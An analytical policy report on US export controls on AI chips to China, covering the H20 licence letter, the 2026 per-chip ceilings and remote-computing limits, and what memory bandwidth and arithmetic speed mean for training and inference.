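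None of these tests shows one H20 outperforming one H100 or H800. In an April 2025 report arguing for controls on the H20, IFP wrote that it was 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, citing a SemiAnalysis article from November 2023, before the H20 was on sale. That figure is almost exactly the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths, so it is best read as an upper limit for decode, and it does not apply to prefill or to large batches. The case for the H20 as an inference chip is stronger on price. Yan and colleagues found that it generated 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the H800, although the H800 was 3.1 times as cost-efficient for training.

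### Large batches, sparse models and compressed caches

The threshold of 37 requests applies to a dense model. In *Think Before You Grid-Search*, Liu (2026) calculated that it rises by a factor of 18, to about 670 requests, for a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3.2 on 16 H20s. The threshold is higher because the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token.

DeepSeek's method of compressing the KV cache, multi-head latent attention, stores a short summary of each token instead of full keys and values. This saves memory but requires more arithmetic whenever the model uses the cache. For conversations of about 8,000 tokens, it brings the threshold back down, to about 225 requests in Liu's calculation.

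Whether an operator can reach 225 requests depends on how the software divides the work. If every chip holds the whole compressed cache, Liu finds that memory runs out at about 70 requests, before arithmetic becomes the limit. If each chip holds the cache for only its own share of the requests, memory can hold about 644. Ant Group uses the second arrangement, and its measurements show output levelling off as the batch grows. Zhang and colleagues measured 675 tokens per second per chip with 32 requests on each chip (512 requests across 16 chips). Raising the batch by half, to 48 per chip, added only 6 percent. They also found that predicting more tokens ahead increased speed by about a fifth for a single request but reduced it at a batch of 32, where the chip had no spare arithmetic capacity.

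The cache also affects which chip is cheapest for decoding. Users do not share it, so a larger batch does not change the amount of arithmetic per byte of cache. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company StepFun, gives figures that imply about 510 operations per byte for DeepSeek-V3, well above the H20's turning point of 74. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, which uses a more conventional cache, needs only about 32. StepFun accordingly calculated that the H800 was the cheapest chip for decoding DeepSeek-V3, while the H20 was the cheapest for Qwen3 235B.

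Some Chinese developers have adapted their models to suit the H20. In *GQLA*, Meng and Pan (2026) modified the attention mechanism of a DeepSeek model so that it can run with either the compressed cache or an expanded one that needs less arithmetic per byte. On eight of the 141-gigabyte H20s, the expanded version generated 22 to 35 percent more tokens per second at the same batch size. The conversion barely changed the model's average score on eight tests, but it made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

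When serving a single user, memory bandwidth still matters much more than arithmetic speed. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 271 tokens per second on eight 141-gigabyte H20s, against 383.7 on NVIDIA's much newer B300. The B300 was 1.4 times as fast, although it has 1.67 times the memory bandwidth and, in the number formats each chip used, about 46 times the peak arithmetic speed. The H20 ran software tuned for that chip, so the comparison probably understates the gap an ordinary operator would see.

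### The growing share of compute spent on generating tokens

When BIS wrote the October 2023 rule, developers used most of the compute for a new model in pretraining, which the H20 does poorly. By early 2025, a larger share of compute went into generating tokens, which the H20 does best, because of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 and the reinforcement learning used to train them.

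Recent figures put generation at about half of the compute in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that when a model was learning to fix software, generation took 54 percent of the time in each step and training took 23 percent, with most of the rest spent setting up and running the software environments. *OrchestrRL* (2026) describes a test system with 40 chips for generation and 32 for training. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which covers a model that operates computers, used 256 chips for each. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) also found that a training step takes about as long as the generation before it, contrary to a common belief that generation dominates.

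These shares overstate the work that suits an H20, because generation in multi-turn tasks includes a lot of prefill. The figures usually quoted for AI computing as a whole are much older. In February 2024, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that inference made up 40 percent of its chips' use.

### How Chinese companies used the H20

IFP estimated that NVIDIA made at least a million H20s in 2024. By early April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million more, for at least $16 billion.

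Ant Group used H20s to serve models and had to work around the chips' slow prefill. Each copy of DeepSeek-R1 ran on 16 chips for reading prompts (prefill) and another 16 for writing answers (decode). H20s were still in wide use in August 2026, according to LMSYS.

Other companies combined H20s with stronger chips they already owned. Alibaba's system, described by Gao and colleagues, sends training and prefill-heavy tasks to H800s and decode-heavy tasks to H20s. Yan and colleagues measured the benefit by comparing three clusters that cost about the same to rent: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and 24 of each. The mixed cluster finished reinforcement learning at least 1.5 times as fast as either of the others. A limit applied to each chip separately will not account for this effect. BIS had blocked further sales of the H800 in 2023, but H20s let Chinese companies do more training with the H800s they had.

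Tencent may have used H20s for pretraining as well. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, found that the public documentation for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model listed the H20 as the training chip. They argue that better software lets companies overcome hardware thresholds, which makes such controls futile. IFP accepts that Tencent probably trained the model on H20s, but notes that the instructions published with the code cover only fine-tuning, a shorter stage after pretraining.

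Even if Tencent did pretrain on H20s, the futility argument seems too strong. The techniques that Gupta and colleagues list, such as 16-bit training and mixture-of-experts designs, also reduce the number of H100s needed for training, so a company limited to H20s still needs about seven times as many chips as one with H100s. The paper also puts the H20 at three quarters of the H100's performance, which matches neither the ratio of their arithmetic speeds nor the ratio of their memory bandwidths.

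### The letter to NVIDIA

On April 9, 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. NVIDIA disclosed this in a securities filing six days later. According to the filing, the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that achieved the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. It applied to exports to China, to other arms-embargoed countries and to companies with headquarters or a parent company in any of them. The government said it was addressing the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. On April 14 it added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

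Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips. NVIDIA warned that it would lose $5.5 billion on unsold H20s and purchase commitments. According to NVIDIA's (2025) quarterly results, the actual charge was $4.5 billion, and H20 sales for the quarter were $4.6 billion, about a tenth of the company's revenue.

This was the first time the memory bandwidth of a finished AI chip determined whether it needed a US licence, but entry 3A090 did not change. The government relied on a separate rule about supercomputers, which it defines as systems that reach 200 petaflops (200,000 trillion operations per second) with 32-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. An exporter needs a licence for even fairly ordinary chips if it knows, or has good reason to believe, that they will be used in such a machine in China. The rule also lets BIS tell a company directly, in what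 lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that a particular product carries too great a risk. The company then needs a licence to export that product, whatever it knows about the customer.

The legal reason does not fit the technical criterion well. The definition of a supercomputer depends on arithmetic speed, the H20's main weakness, while the letter covered chips based on their bandwidth. The supercomputer rule was probably the quickest authority available for addressing the actual concern, which was inference.

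### The reported thresholds

NVIDIA's filing gave no numbers. The Financial Times reported a week after the letter that Intel had given its Chinese customers three, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*, which carried a Reuters summary. A chip would need a licence if it had any of the following:

- total DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more
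- input and output bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes per second or more
- a total of 1,700 gigabytes per second or more for the two together

BIS did not publish these figures, and other coverage, such as TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025), relies on the same newspaper report. The figures are also stricter than the wording in NVIDIA's filing. A chip with half the H20's memory bandwidth, or about 2,000 gigabytes per second, would not "achieve" the H20's bandwidth, but it would be well above the limit of 1,400. Either Intel received different terms or the filing described them loosely.

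The H20's memory bandwidth is almost three times the first limit. Its input and output bandwidth, counting the links to other chips and the connection to the server, is about 1,028 gigabytes per second, which is below the second limit. Its combined bandwidth of about 5,000 gigabytes per second is almost three times the third limit.

The third test stops a designer from approaching the limits of both other tests at once. A chip with 1,390 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 1,090 of input and output would pass the first two tests but fail the third, because the two figures add up to 2,480. A chip could stay within all three limits with three stacks of HBM2E, which together provide about 1,380 gigabytes per second, or a single stack of HBM3, as long as its other connections were slow.

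NVIDIA seems to have designed its next chip for China to stay under the memory bandwidth limit. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the RTX Pro 6000D, which uses the GDDR memory found in gaming cards, had a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second. That is 2 gigabytes per second below the reported threshold, which makes the Financial Times's figure more credible.

### How a private letter differs from a published parameter

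A letter can take effect immediately, an advantage BIS had already used in 2023. Its October rule that year was not due to apply until November 17, but IFP notes that the government told NVIDIA on October 23 to stop exporting H800s at once. The process was slower for the HBM control of December 2024, so Chinese companies were able to import millions of memory stacks before they needed a licence. NVIDIA had no grace period to ship its existing H20 orders.

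The disadvantage of a letter is that it binds only the company that receives it, while a published limit applies to every manufacturer. Officials have to identify and write to each supplier, and a supplier without a letter may not know what the limit is. Customers and investors learned about the 2025 requirement from a securities filing and a leak.

The public also got no definitions, so it is unclear whether the reported limit on input and output bandwidth counts traffic in both directions, or whether a slow connection to ordinary server memory counts as DRAM bandwidth. Companies had asked BIS similar questions about the 2022 rule, and BIS answered some of them publicly a year later. When BIS sets limits in a private letter, only the recipient can ask, and competitors do not see the answer.

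Officials had already made private decisions about particular chips. Fortune (2024) reported that in March 2024 they told AMD that a chip it had weakened to comply with the rules was still too powerful to sell in China without a licence. A designer who cannot rely on the published thresholds has less reason to build a chip just below them. That may be useful to the government, but also makes it harder for companies to plan products that officials would accept. IFP supported a letter as an immediate measure and wanted BIS to follow it with a published rule on inference chips.

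### The reversal and China's response

The requirement stopped H20 sales for about three months. In July 2025 the government assured NVIDIA that it would grant licences for the H20, and gave AMD a similar assurance for the MI308. Fortune (2025) describes the decision as part of a trade truce with China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reportedly linked the decision to Chinese exports of rare-earth metals, which US manufacturers need.

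In August the two companies agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these chips in China in exchange for the licences, according to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. That would have been $2.4 billion on the $16 billion of orders reported in April. The payment does not depend on any property of the chip or reduce the risk the government gave as its reason for the letter. Within five months the H20 had gone from needing no licence, to being effectively banned, to being licensed in exchange for a share of the revenue.

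Few of the expected sales followed. NVIDIA reported no H20 sales to customers in China for the quarter that ended in late July. In August the Chinese government reportedly warned companies that the chips might contain a backdoor for the United States. NVIDIA denied that they did. Reuters reported that month that NVIDIA had told its suppliers to stop production. Becher writes that in September China's internet regulator barred technology companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips and told them to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D.

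McGuire thinks the refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips, since Chinese companies were short of computing power. The US decision in December 2025 to allow sales of the much stronger H200 is consistent with that view. But China also had a long-term policy of replacing US chips with its own, and a ban on the H20 served both aims.

### The debate over selling the H20

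People who disagreed about the H20 often used different measures. IFP pointed out that the 1.3 million chips on order were more than six times as many as in Colossus, then the largest AI cluster. They equalled about 200,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, roughly the size of Colossus, but almost 1.6 million in memory bandwidth. The order was therefore much more concerning for a government worried about reasoning models and reinforcement learning than for one worried mainly about pretraining.

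IFP based its legal case on supercomputers. It calculated that about 2,700 H20s reach 200 petaflops and would fit easily within the volume limit, so the buyers would have needed almost 500 separate clusters to stay below the threshold. That calculation uses the H20's speed in TF32, which is less precise than true 32-bit numbers. At the chip's 32-bit speed of 44 trillion operations per second, each cluster could hold about 4,500 chips, and the buyers would have needed about 300 clusters. The conclusion changes little, because companies that buy hundreds of thousands of chips normally put many more than 4,500 in one place.

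The evidence that Tencent had already broken the rule is weaker. IFP estimates that training Hunyuan-Large on fewer than 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months, and infers that Tencent probably used more. The inference assumes that Tencent did the pretraining on H20s, which the published code does not show.

Supporters of sales argued that the H20 was too weak to matter much. Lutnick called it NVIDIA's "fourth best chip" and said the United States should "keep one step ahead of what they can build" so that Chinese companies would continue to buy American chips. On paper, Huawei's Ascend 910C already had about five times the H20's arithmetic speed and four fifths of its memory bandwidth. The H20's only advantages were that bandwidth and NVIDIA's more mature software. But this comparison does not account for quantity, which was the critics' main point. China could not make enough 910Cs,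 and a million H20s would add computing power that it had no other way to get.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that sales would keep Huawei from gaining a "giant market share". This holds only if Huawei would otherwise have sold more chips. McGuire estimates that even under generous assumptions, Huawei produced about 5 percent as much total computing power as NVIDIA in 2025, and that this figure will fall to 2 percent in 2027. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, NVIDIA's sales barely reduce Huawei's in the short run. Sacks's argument is stronger over a longer period, because a protected market gives Huawei steady demand and Chinese engineers a reason to improve its software.

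The best-supported argument for allowing sales is that they keep China dependent on US software. Jay Dawani, who runs the AI software company Lemurian Labs, told Becher that about three quarters of the chips used to train AI models in Chinese data centres ran on CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. The work on DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows that engineers were still tuning new models for the H20 in August 2026, a year after NVIDIA reportedly stopped making it. Critics can reply that this tuning also made the chips more useful to China, and that the dependence lasts only as long as the Chinese government tolerates it. The government's orders in August and September 2025 suggest that it wanted to limit that dependence even if doing so somewhat hurt Chinese companies.

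The two sides also disagreed about who would lose if NVIDIA could not sell to China. IFP argued that NVIDIA could sell every chip it made, so factory capacity used for H20s came at the expense of American customers. NVIDIA's $4.5 billion charge shows that this argument did not hold for chips it had already built or components it had committed to buy. The argument is stronger for future production, since NVIDIA could use the capacity for other chips. NVIDIA's revenue in the quarter of the ban was 69 percent higher than a year earlier, which suggests that it could lose H20 sales without much damage to its ability to develop new chips.

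## The 2026 rules: limits per chip and per data centre

The April 2025 letter brought the memory bandwidth of finished chips into US export policy, but BIS did not publish the limit. In January 2026, BIS published a different, much higher limit in a rule that makes it easier to sell NVIDIA's H200 to China. In November, it added a limit on the total computing power that a foreign data centre can supply to Chinese companies without a licence.

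### The January ceilings

Under the January rule, BIS reviews an application case by case if the chip meets both of these conditions:

- its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000
- its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second

The chip must also go from the United States to a user located in China or Macau. If the chip reaches either limit, BIS still presumes denial. A designer therefore has to keep both numbers below their limits, whereas in October 2022 reducing one was enough.

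A chip just under both ceilings would be better than an H200 at every stage of inference. Running a model with 70 gigabytes of weights, it could generate up to 93 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 69 on an H200 and 48 on an H100. It would need at least 107 milliseconds to process a 2,000-token prompt, compared with 141 on the other two.

Total DRAM bandwidth includes HBM inside the package and other memory outside it, such as the GDDR chips on a gaming card. SRAM on the processor is not DRAM, so its bandwidth does not count. Interconnect bandwidth is the total in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, except links to other chips in the same package.

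The January rule does not cap interconnect bandwidth, and it does not count traffic to remote DRAM as DRAM bandwidth if the link already counts as interconnect. A chip could therefore read 5,000 gigabytes per second from its own HBM and another 2,000 from a remote pool of memory and still be below the DRAM bandwidth limit of 6,500. However, officials would see the high interconnect figure in the application and could refuse the licence.

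Applicants must report five specifications: TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, in-package DRAM capacity, and peak power consumption. The independent laboratory must confirm that the first four are no higher than the application states. It must do this in the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan have to pass through the country on their way to China.

### Four chips against the ceilings

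The table compares four chips with the ceilings. The TPP figures for the B300 and B30A include their fast 4-bit arithmetic, and those for the B30A are based on the assumption that it is half a B300.

| Chip | TPP (ceiling 21,000) | Total DRAM bandwidth in GB/s (ceiling 6,500) | Ceiling it fails | Review of exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Neither | Case by case |
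| AMD MI325X | ~20,900 | ~6,000 | Neither | Case by case |
| NVIDIA B30A | ~28,000 | ~4,000 | TPP | Presumption of denial |
| NVIDIA B300 | ~56,000 | ~8,000 | Both | Presumption of denial |

The MI325X is less than 1 percent below the TPP ceiling and about 8 percent below the memory ceiling. BIS names it in the rule as an example of an eligible chip, so officials probably set the ceilings to fit it. NVIDIA, by contrast, had designed the H20 to fit earlier limits.

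The B30A exceeds the TPP ceiling only because of its 4-bit speed. Its 16-bit speed would give a TPP of about 18,000, well under the ceiling. If NVIDIA slowed the 4-bit arithmetic by a little over a quarter, the chip would pass without losing any speed at 8 or 16 bits. For most developers, it would then have somewhat more usable arithmetic speed than an H200, but about 17 percent less memory bandwidth.

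None of the four chips fails only the memory bandwidth ceiling. In practice, the ceiling keeps out a future chip built like the H20, with modest arithmetic performance and very fast memory. For example, a chip with the arithmetic performance of an H200 and the memory bandwidth of a B300 would pass the TPP limit but fail the bandwidth limit.

### Which chips need a licence

Entry 3A090, rather than the January ceilings, determines whether a chip needs a licence. Its main threshold was still a TPP of 4,800 in Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The H200's TPP is 3.3 times that figure. IFP's statement that the H200 exceeds the thresholds by almost ten times is correct for the lower threshold of 1,600 that applies to dense data-centre chips.

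BIS made the January changes in the parts of its regulations that cover review policies and applications, and left the Control List alone. The result depends on the route and the buyer as well as the chip:

| Export | Licence needed? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| H200 from the United States to a user in China | Yes | Case by case, with conditions |
| H200 from another country to China | Yes | Presumption of denial |
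| H200 to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| B300 from the United States to a user in China | Yes | Presumption of denial |

A Chinese cloud company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one it owns in Malaysia. This is odd if the concern is how the company uses the chips, but the buyer and location are easier to name on a licence when the data centre is in China.

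BIS does not appear to have added the H20 letter's memory criterion to 3A090. The January rule did not amend that entry. The November rule amended the Control List, but Morrison Foerster mentions no new memory threshold among the rule's main changes, and the only deletion it describes is the Diffusion Rule's entry for AI model weights.

The memory bandwidth ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes per second does not fill this gap, because it applies only to chips that need a licence. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,500 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second would be outside 3A090. To restrict its export, BIS would have to write to the manufacturer, as it did to NVIDIA in 2025, or rely on what the exporter knew about the buyer.

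### The supply conditions and the 50 percent cap

To qualify for case-by-case review, the aggregate TPP of a product exported to China and Macau must also not exceed 50 percent of the aggregate TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States. For a single chip model, this means exporting at most one chip for every two shipped to those customers. IFP reports that xAI's Colossus cluster contained 50,000 H200s in June 2025. If all of them count as US shipments, they alone would allow NVIDIA to export 25,000 H200s to China.

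The count runs from the product's first US sale to the date of the application. A popular older chip therefore has a large allowance, but the allowance stops growing when US buyers switch to newer models. The cap applies to each product separately, so exports of AMD's MI325X do not use up the allowance for the H200. China's total imports have no fixed limit.

The cap also discourages chips designed only for China, because a product with no US customers has an allowance of zero. NVIDIA could not use the case-by-case policy for a B30A with slower 4-bit arithmetic unless it also sold that version in the United States. The rule's summary further limits the policy to chips already on sale there when BIS published the rule, although applicants do not have to certify that their chip was on sale by that date.

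The exporter must also certify that its exports will not delay any US order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for US users. The capacity condition is hard to meet for newly made H200s. IFP notes that the H200 and the Blackwell generation both use TSMC's 4-nanometre technology and compete for much of the same HBM and packaging capacity. When that capacity is full, every H200 made for China reduces Blackwell output by a fraction of a chip. On a strict reading, NVIDIA could then export only chips already in stock.

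Other conditions concern how the buyer uses the chips. The exporter has to describe the buyer's physical security and list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, it and its customers need BIS's approval to share the weights of models trained on them with users the licence does not name. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models. Read literally, this condition would stop them from doing so with a model trained on rented H200s unless BIS agreed.

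### The dispute over H200 sales

IFP published its case against the sales on December 7, 2025, shortly before news broke that the Commerce Department would allow them. Before the decision, the B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of the best chip that NVIDIA could hope to sell in China. After it, the ratio was 3.54.

Much of IFP's argument compares the H200 with the chips Chinese companies could otherwise get. The H200 is about 32 percent faster at arithmetic than Huawei's Ascend 910C and has 50 percent more memory bandwidth, and Huawei did not plan to match it until the end of 2027 at the earliest. In December 2025, chips from the H200's generation, Hopper, were still the main chips in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters. IFP expected Hopper chips to remain useful for training leading models throughout 2026, because earlier generations had lasted about four years.

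IFP estimated that Chinese developers could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50 percent more money. The premium for the B30A, which the government had refused to approve, would have been about 20 percent. IFP found that H200 and Blackwell chips were about equally cost-effective for many inference tasks, but that Blackwell was up to five times as cost-effective for the tasks that suit it best.

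NVIDIA claims in its marketing that Blackwell has 30 times the H200's inference performance. IFP halves that figure because AI companies were not yet making full use of 4-bit arithmetic. Part of the remaining 15-fold lead comes from a test in which poor networking cut the H200s' performance by a factor of 3.5. For a model that does not need a large group of chips, correcting for this as well would leave Blackwell with about four times the performance per chip, before accounting for the H200's lower price.

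The report also estimates how sales would affect the US and Chinese shares of the AI computing power produced in 2026. The figures below show the US advantage over China. The first row is for a scenario without smuggling.

| Scenario | Blackwell counted at 8 bits | Blackwell counted at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| No exports to China | 21 times | 49 times |
| H200 exports without a quantity limit | 1.3 to 4.0 times | 2.1 to 6.7 times |

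These estimates are for a more permissive policy than the one BIS adopted a month later, since the January rule includes the 50 percent cap and the supply conditions. They also depend on how much Chinese companies would spend and on whether their government would subsidise the purchases by up to $15 billion. The ranges are wide largely because the number of chips sold varies. At 8 bits, going from low to high Chinese demand reduces the US advantage by a factor of three, even though the chip is the same.

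BIS briefly justifies the change by saying that it secures the national security benefits of US leadership in AI. Supporters of H20 sales had already made the fuller arguments for selling, which are that American chips take sales from Huawei and keep Chinese developers dependent on NVIDIA's software. The software argument is probably stronger for the H200, because developers can use it for training as well as decode. The argument about Huawei's sales has the same weakness as before, and IFP also expected the Chinese government to keep demand for Huawei's chips high by requiring some buyers to use them.

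The case against large sales seems stronger than the case against any sales at all, because a few tens of thousands of H200s would not change the ratio between the two countries much, but a million would.

### Chinese supply in late 2026

Under the January rule, BIS still had to approve the application for each sale, the exporter had to meet the conditions, and the Chinese government had to let the buyer import the chips. IFP expected strong demand because China had no equivalent to the H200 and had not restricted the chip as it had the H20.

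Reports from the end of the year suggest that licensed chips had not met that demand. In November, Downing (2026) wrote in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that NVIDIA's computing power was running short for Chinese companies, both to rent abroad and to buy as cards that complied with the rules. NVIDIA had imposed a 51 percent non-Chinese quota on its cloud partners, and the black-market price of a B300 rack had risen to $2.8 million. The price is weaker evidence about the H200, since buyers may pay extra for a B300 because it is above the January ceilings.

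Chips were apparently smuggled on a large scale. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 chips.

As public evidence, they point out that China recorded server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times the server exports Taiwan recorded to China. Part of the gap arises because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The category also includes servers without AI chips. But the average price of the servers arriving from Indonesia and Malaysia was $350,000 to $450,000, much more than an ordinary server costs.

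Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be about 220,000 chips. Few of them can have been licensed H200s, because BIS presumes denial for shipments to China from third countries. Nanos and colleagues believe that even more chips came through the United States. Licensed H200s must also ship from there, and trade statistics do not separate them from smuggled chips, so these figures do not show how many H200s BIS licensed or China accepted.

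### The November limit on remote computing

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover the supply of computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy B300s and rent them to a company that could not have imported them.

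BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, restricts remote access to advanced chips by companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre will supply more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to such companies. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

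The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

The requirement continues after the first sale. If a data centre later starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator must get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027. Morrison Foerster adds that the chips remain controlled even when built into a foreign-made product, however small their share of its value.

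BIS calls the new requirement "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese companies already needed a licence to receive the chips themselves. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's statements on the legality of earlier rental arrangements as significant but contestable.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. BIS considers these systems less of a threat. But the same chips can run a language model, so the exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, which is harder to check than how many there are.

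#### Linked sites

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid it just by dividing its chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities on a common network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites with 400 H100s each for Chinese customers would exceed the threshold, although each site alone is below it.

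The firm advises operators to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese companies from the rest. It also names the counting method as one of the main issues for public comment. One question is how to count a chip that serves Chinese and other customers at different times of day. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

#### The exclusion of HBM

The control covers the chips in 3A090.a and b, the servers and other products that contain them, and related software and technology. It leaves out 3A090.c, the paragraph on HBM. This makes sense for loose memory stacks, which a data centre can't use until they are packaged with a processor. The existing HBM controls still apply to them.

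HBM inside a finished chip moves with the chip and falls under the same licence requirement, but it adds nothing to aggregate TPP. A data centre full of H200s therefore counts the same towards the threshold as one with the same number of H100s.

#### Early effects

Within weeks of the rule, according to Nanos and colleagues, NVIDIA reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the Southeast Asian countries newly subject to the licence requirement, and data centres with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, reported that the head of Liquid Compute saw Asian operators "trying to broker it into the US".

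It is hard to tell how much of this came from the 12 million threshold, because the separate licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries took effect on the same day. That requirement applies to any number of chips but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

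### How many chips make 12 million

Dividing the threshold by the TPP of one chip gives the limit in chips. For an H100 or H200, 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is about 757.96, so 757 chips are within the limit and 758 exceed it. For a B300, with a TPP of about 56,000, the limit is about 214 chips.

Multiplying each number by the bandwidth of one chip gives the total memory bandwidth of the largest fleet that stays within the limit:

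| Chip | Chips within the limit | Peak 8-bit speed (quintillion operations per second) | Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Total memory (TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2,403 | 1.50 | ~4,900 | 192 |
| H100 | 757 | 1.50 | ~2,540 | 61 |
| H200 | 757 | 1.50 | ~3,630 | 107 |
| MI325X | ~574 | ~1.50 | ~3,440 | ~147 |
| B300 | ~214 | ~0.96 | ~1,710 | ~62 |

All five fleets have almost the same aggregate TPP, but the H200s have 2.1 times the memory bandwidth of the B300s, and the A100s have 2.9 times. An operator that wants to generate as many tokens as possible for Chinese customers without a licence should therefore choose H200s over B300s. The A100s would provide even more bandwidth but need far more space and power.

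The B300 fleet is also about a third slower at 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, because its TPP reflects its fast 4-bit arithmetic. The threshold is therefore considerably stricter on the newest chips than on older ones for a customer who cannot use 4-bit numbers.

The difference would be even larger with H20s. About 5,070 H20s add up to 12 million TPP, and their total memory bandwidth is about 20,300 terabytes per second, 12 times that of the B300s. But the H20 is outside 3A090, so the new control does not cover it. The reported terms of the 2025 letter also do not clearly cover a sale to a Malaysian-owned data centre. A data centre that used only H20s could apparently use any number of them to serve Chinese companies. Few new H20s are likely to be available, though, because NVIDIA reportedly stopped production in 2025.

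The threshold is low compared with the clusters that leading developers use, but a company could still train a model the size of DeepSeek V3 within it in about five months. DeepSeek pretrained V3 in 54 days on 2,048 H800s, which have an aggregate TPP of about 32 million. At the same efficiency, 757 H100s would need about 147 days. The older supercomputer rule allows about 3,000 H100s in one place before its threshold of 200 petaflops applies, so the new limit is roughly four times as strict for that chip.

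Used for inference, the same 757 chips could generate about 1.6 million tokens per second with a DeepSeek model. This estimate is based on the LMSYS test on H100s and leaves out the chips needed for prefill. BIS wrote that it wanted to restrict computing power sufficient for "training or running" advanced models, but a limit that ignores memory bandwidth is better suited to restricting training than running.

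### When quantity matters more than the quality of each chip

A buyer can often replace one strong chip with several weaker ones. A company would need about 227,000 H200s to match the 8-bit arithmetic throughput of 100,000 B300s, and about 680,000 to match their 4-bit throughput, because the H200 has to do 4-bit arithmetic in a longer format. Matching their memory bandwidth would take only 167,000 H200s.

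IFP estimates that an H200 cluster would cost around 50 percent more than a B300 cluster that is equally fast at 8-bit arithmetic. The chips alone would cost about 43 percent more, since an H200 offers about 70 percent of the B300's 8-bit arithmetic per dollar. The rest of the difference probably comes from housing and connecting more than twice as many chips. A government that considers AI a strategic priority might well pay that premium. If developers made full use of 4-bit arithmetic, the H200 cluster would cost about five times as much as the B300 cluster, which is a much more serious obstacle.

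Adding chips helps most when the work divides into independent pieces. Serving many users is the clearest case, because one user's answer does not depend on another's. Generating practice answers for reinforcement learning also divides well. If each chip or small group of chips can hold a complete copy of the model, ten groups produce about ten times as many tokens as one. A fleet's total memory bandwidth is then a good guide to how much decoding it can do, and a per-chip limit has little effect unless the buyer also struggles to get enough chips.

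Quality matters more when a single task has to run quickly. With H200s in ordinary servers, the network cards would still limit DeepSeek-V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user. Buying more chips would let a company serve more users, but it would not speed up the answers each one gets. This matters for AI agents, which may work through thousands of steps in order. The bottleneck here is the speed of the connections between chips, which neither of the 2026 rules limits.

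Large training runs are somewhere in between. Using more chips adds communication, as it would have for DeepSeek, and makes it more likely that a chip fails and stops the whole run. Both problems make training on H200s more expensive but not impossible, as the many large Hopper clusters in the United States show.

A shortage of chips also makes quality more important. Huawei cannot make up for a weaker design by producing more chips, because its supply of memory and logic dies is limited. Chinese companies that could import H200s without a quantity limit would not have that problem, so the 50 percent cap in the January rule may matter more than its two ceilings. Colossus alone would justify 25,000 H200s, with an aggregate TPP of almost 400 million. That is 33 times what a foreign data centre can supply to Chinese companies without a licence.

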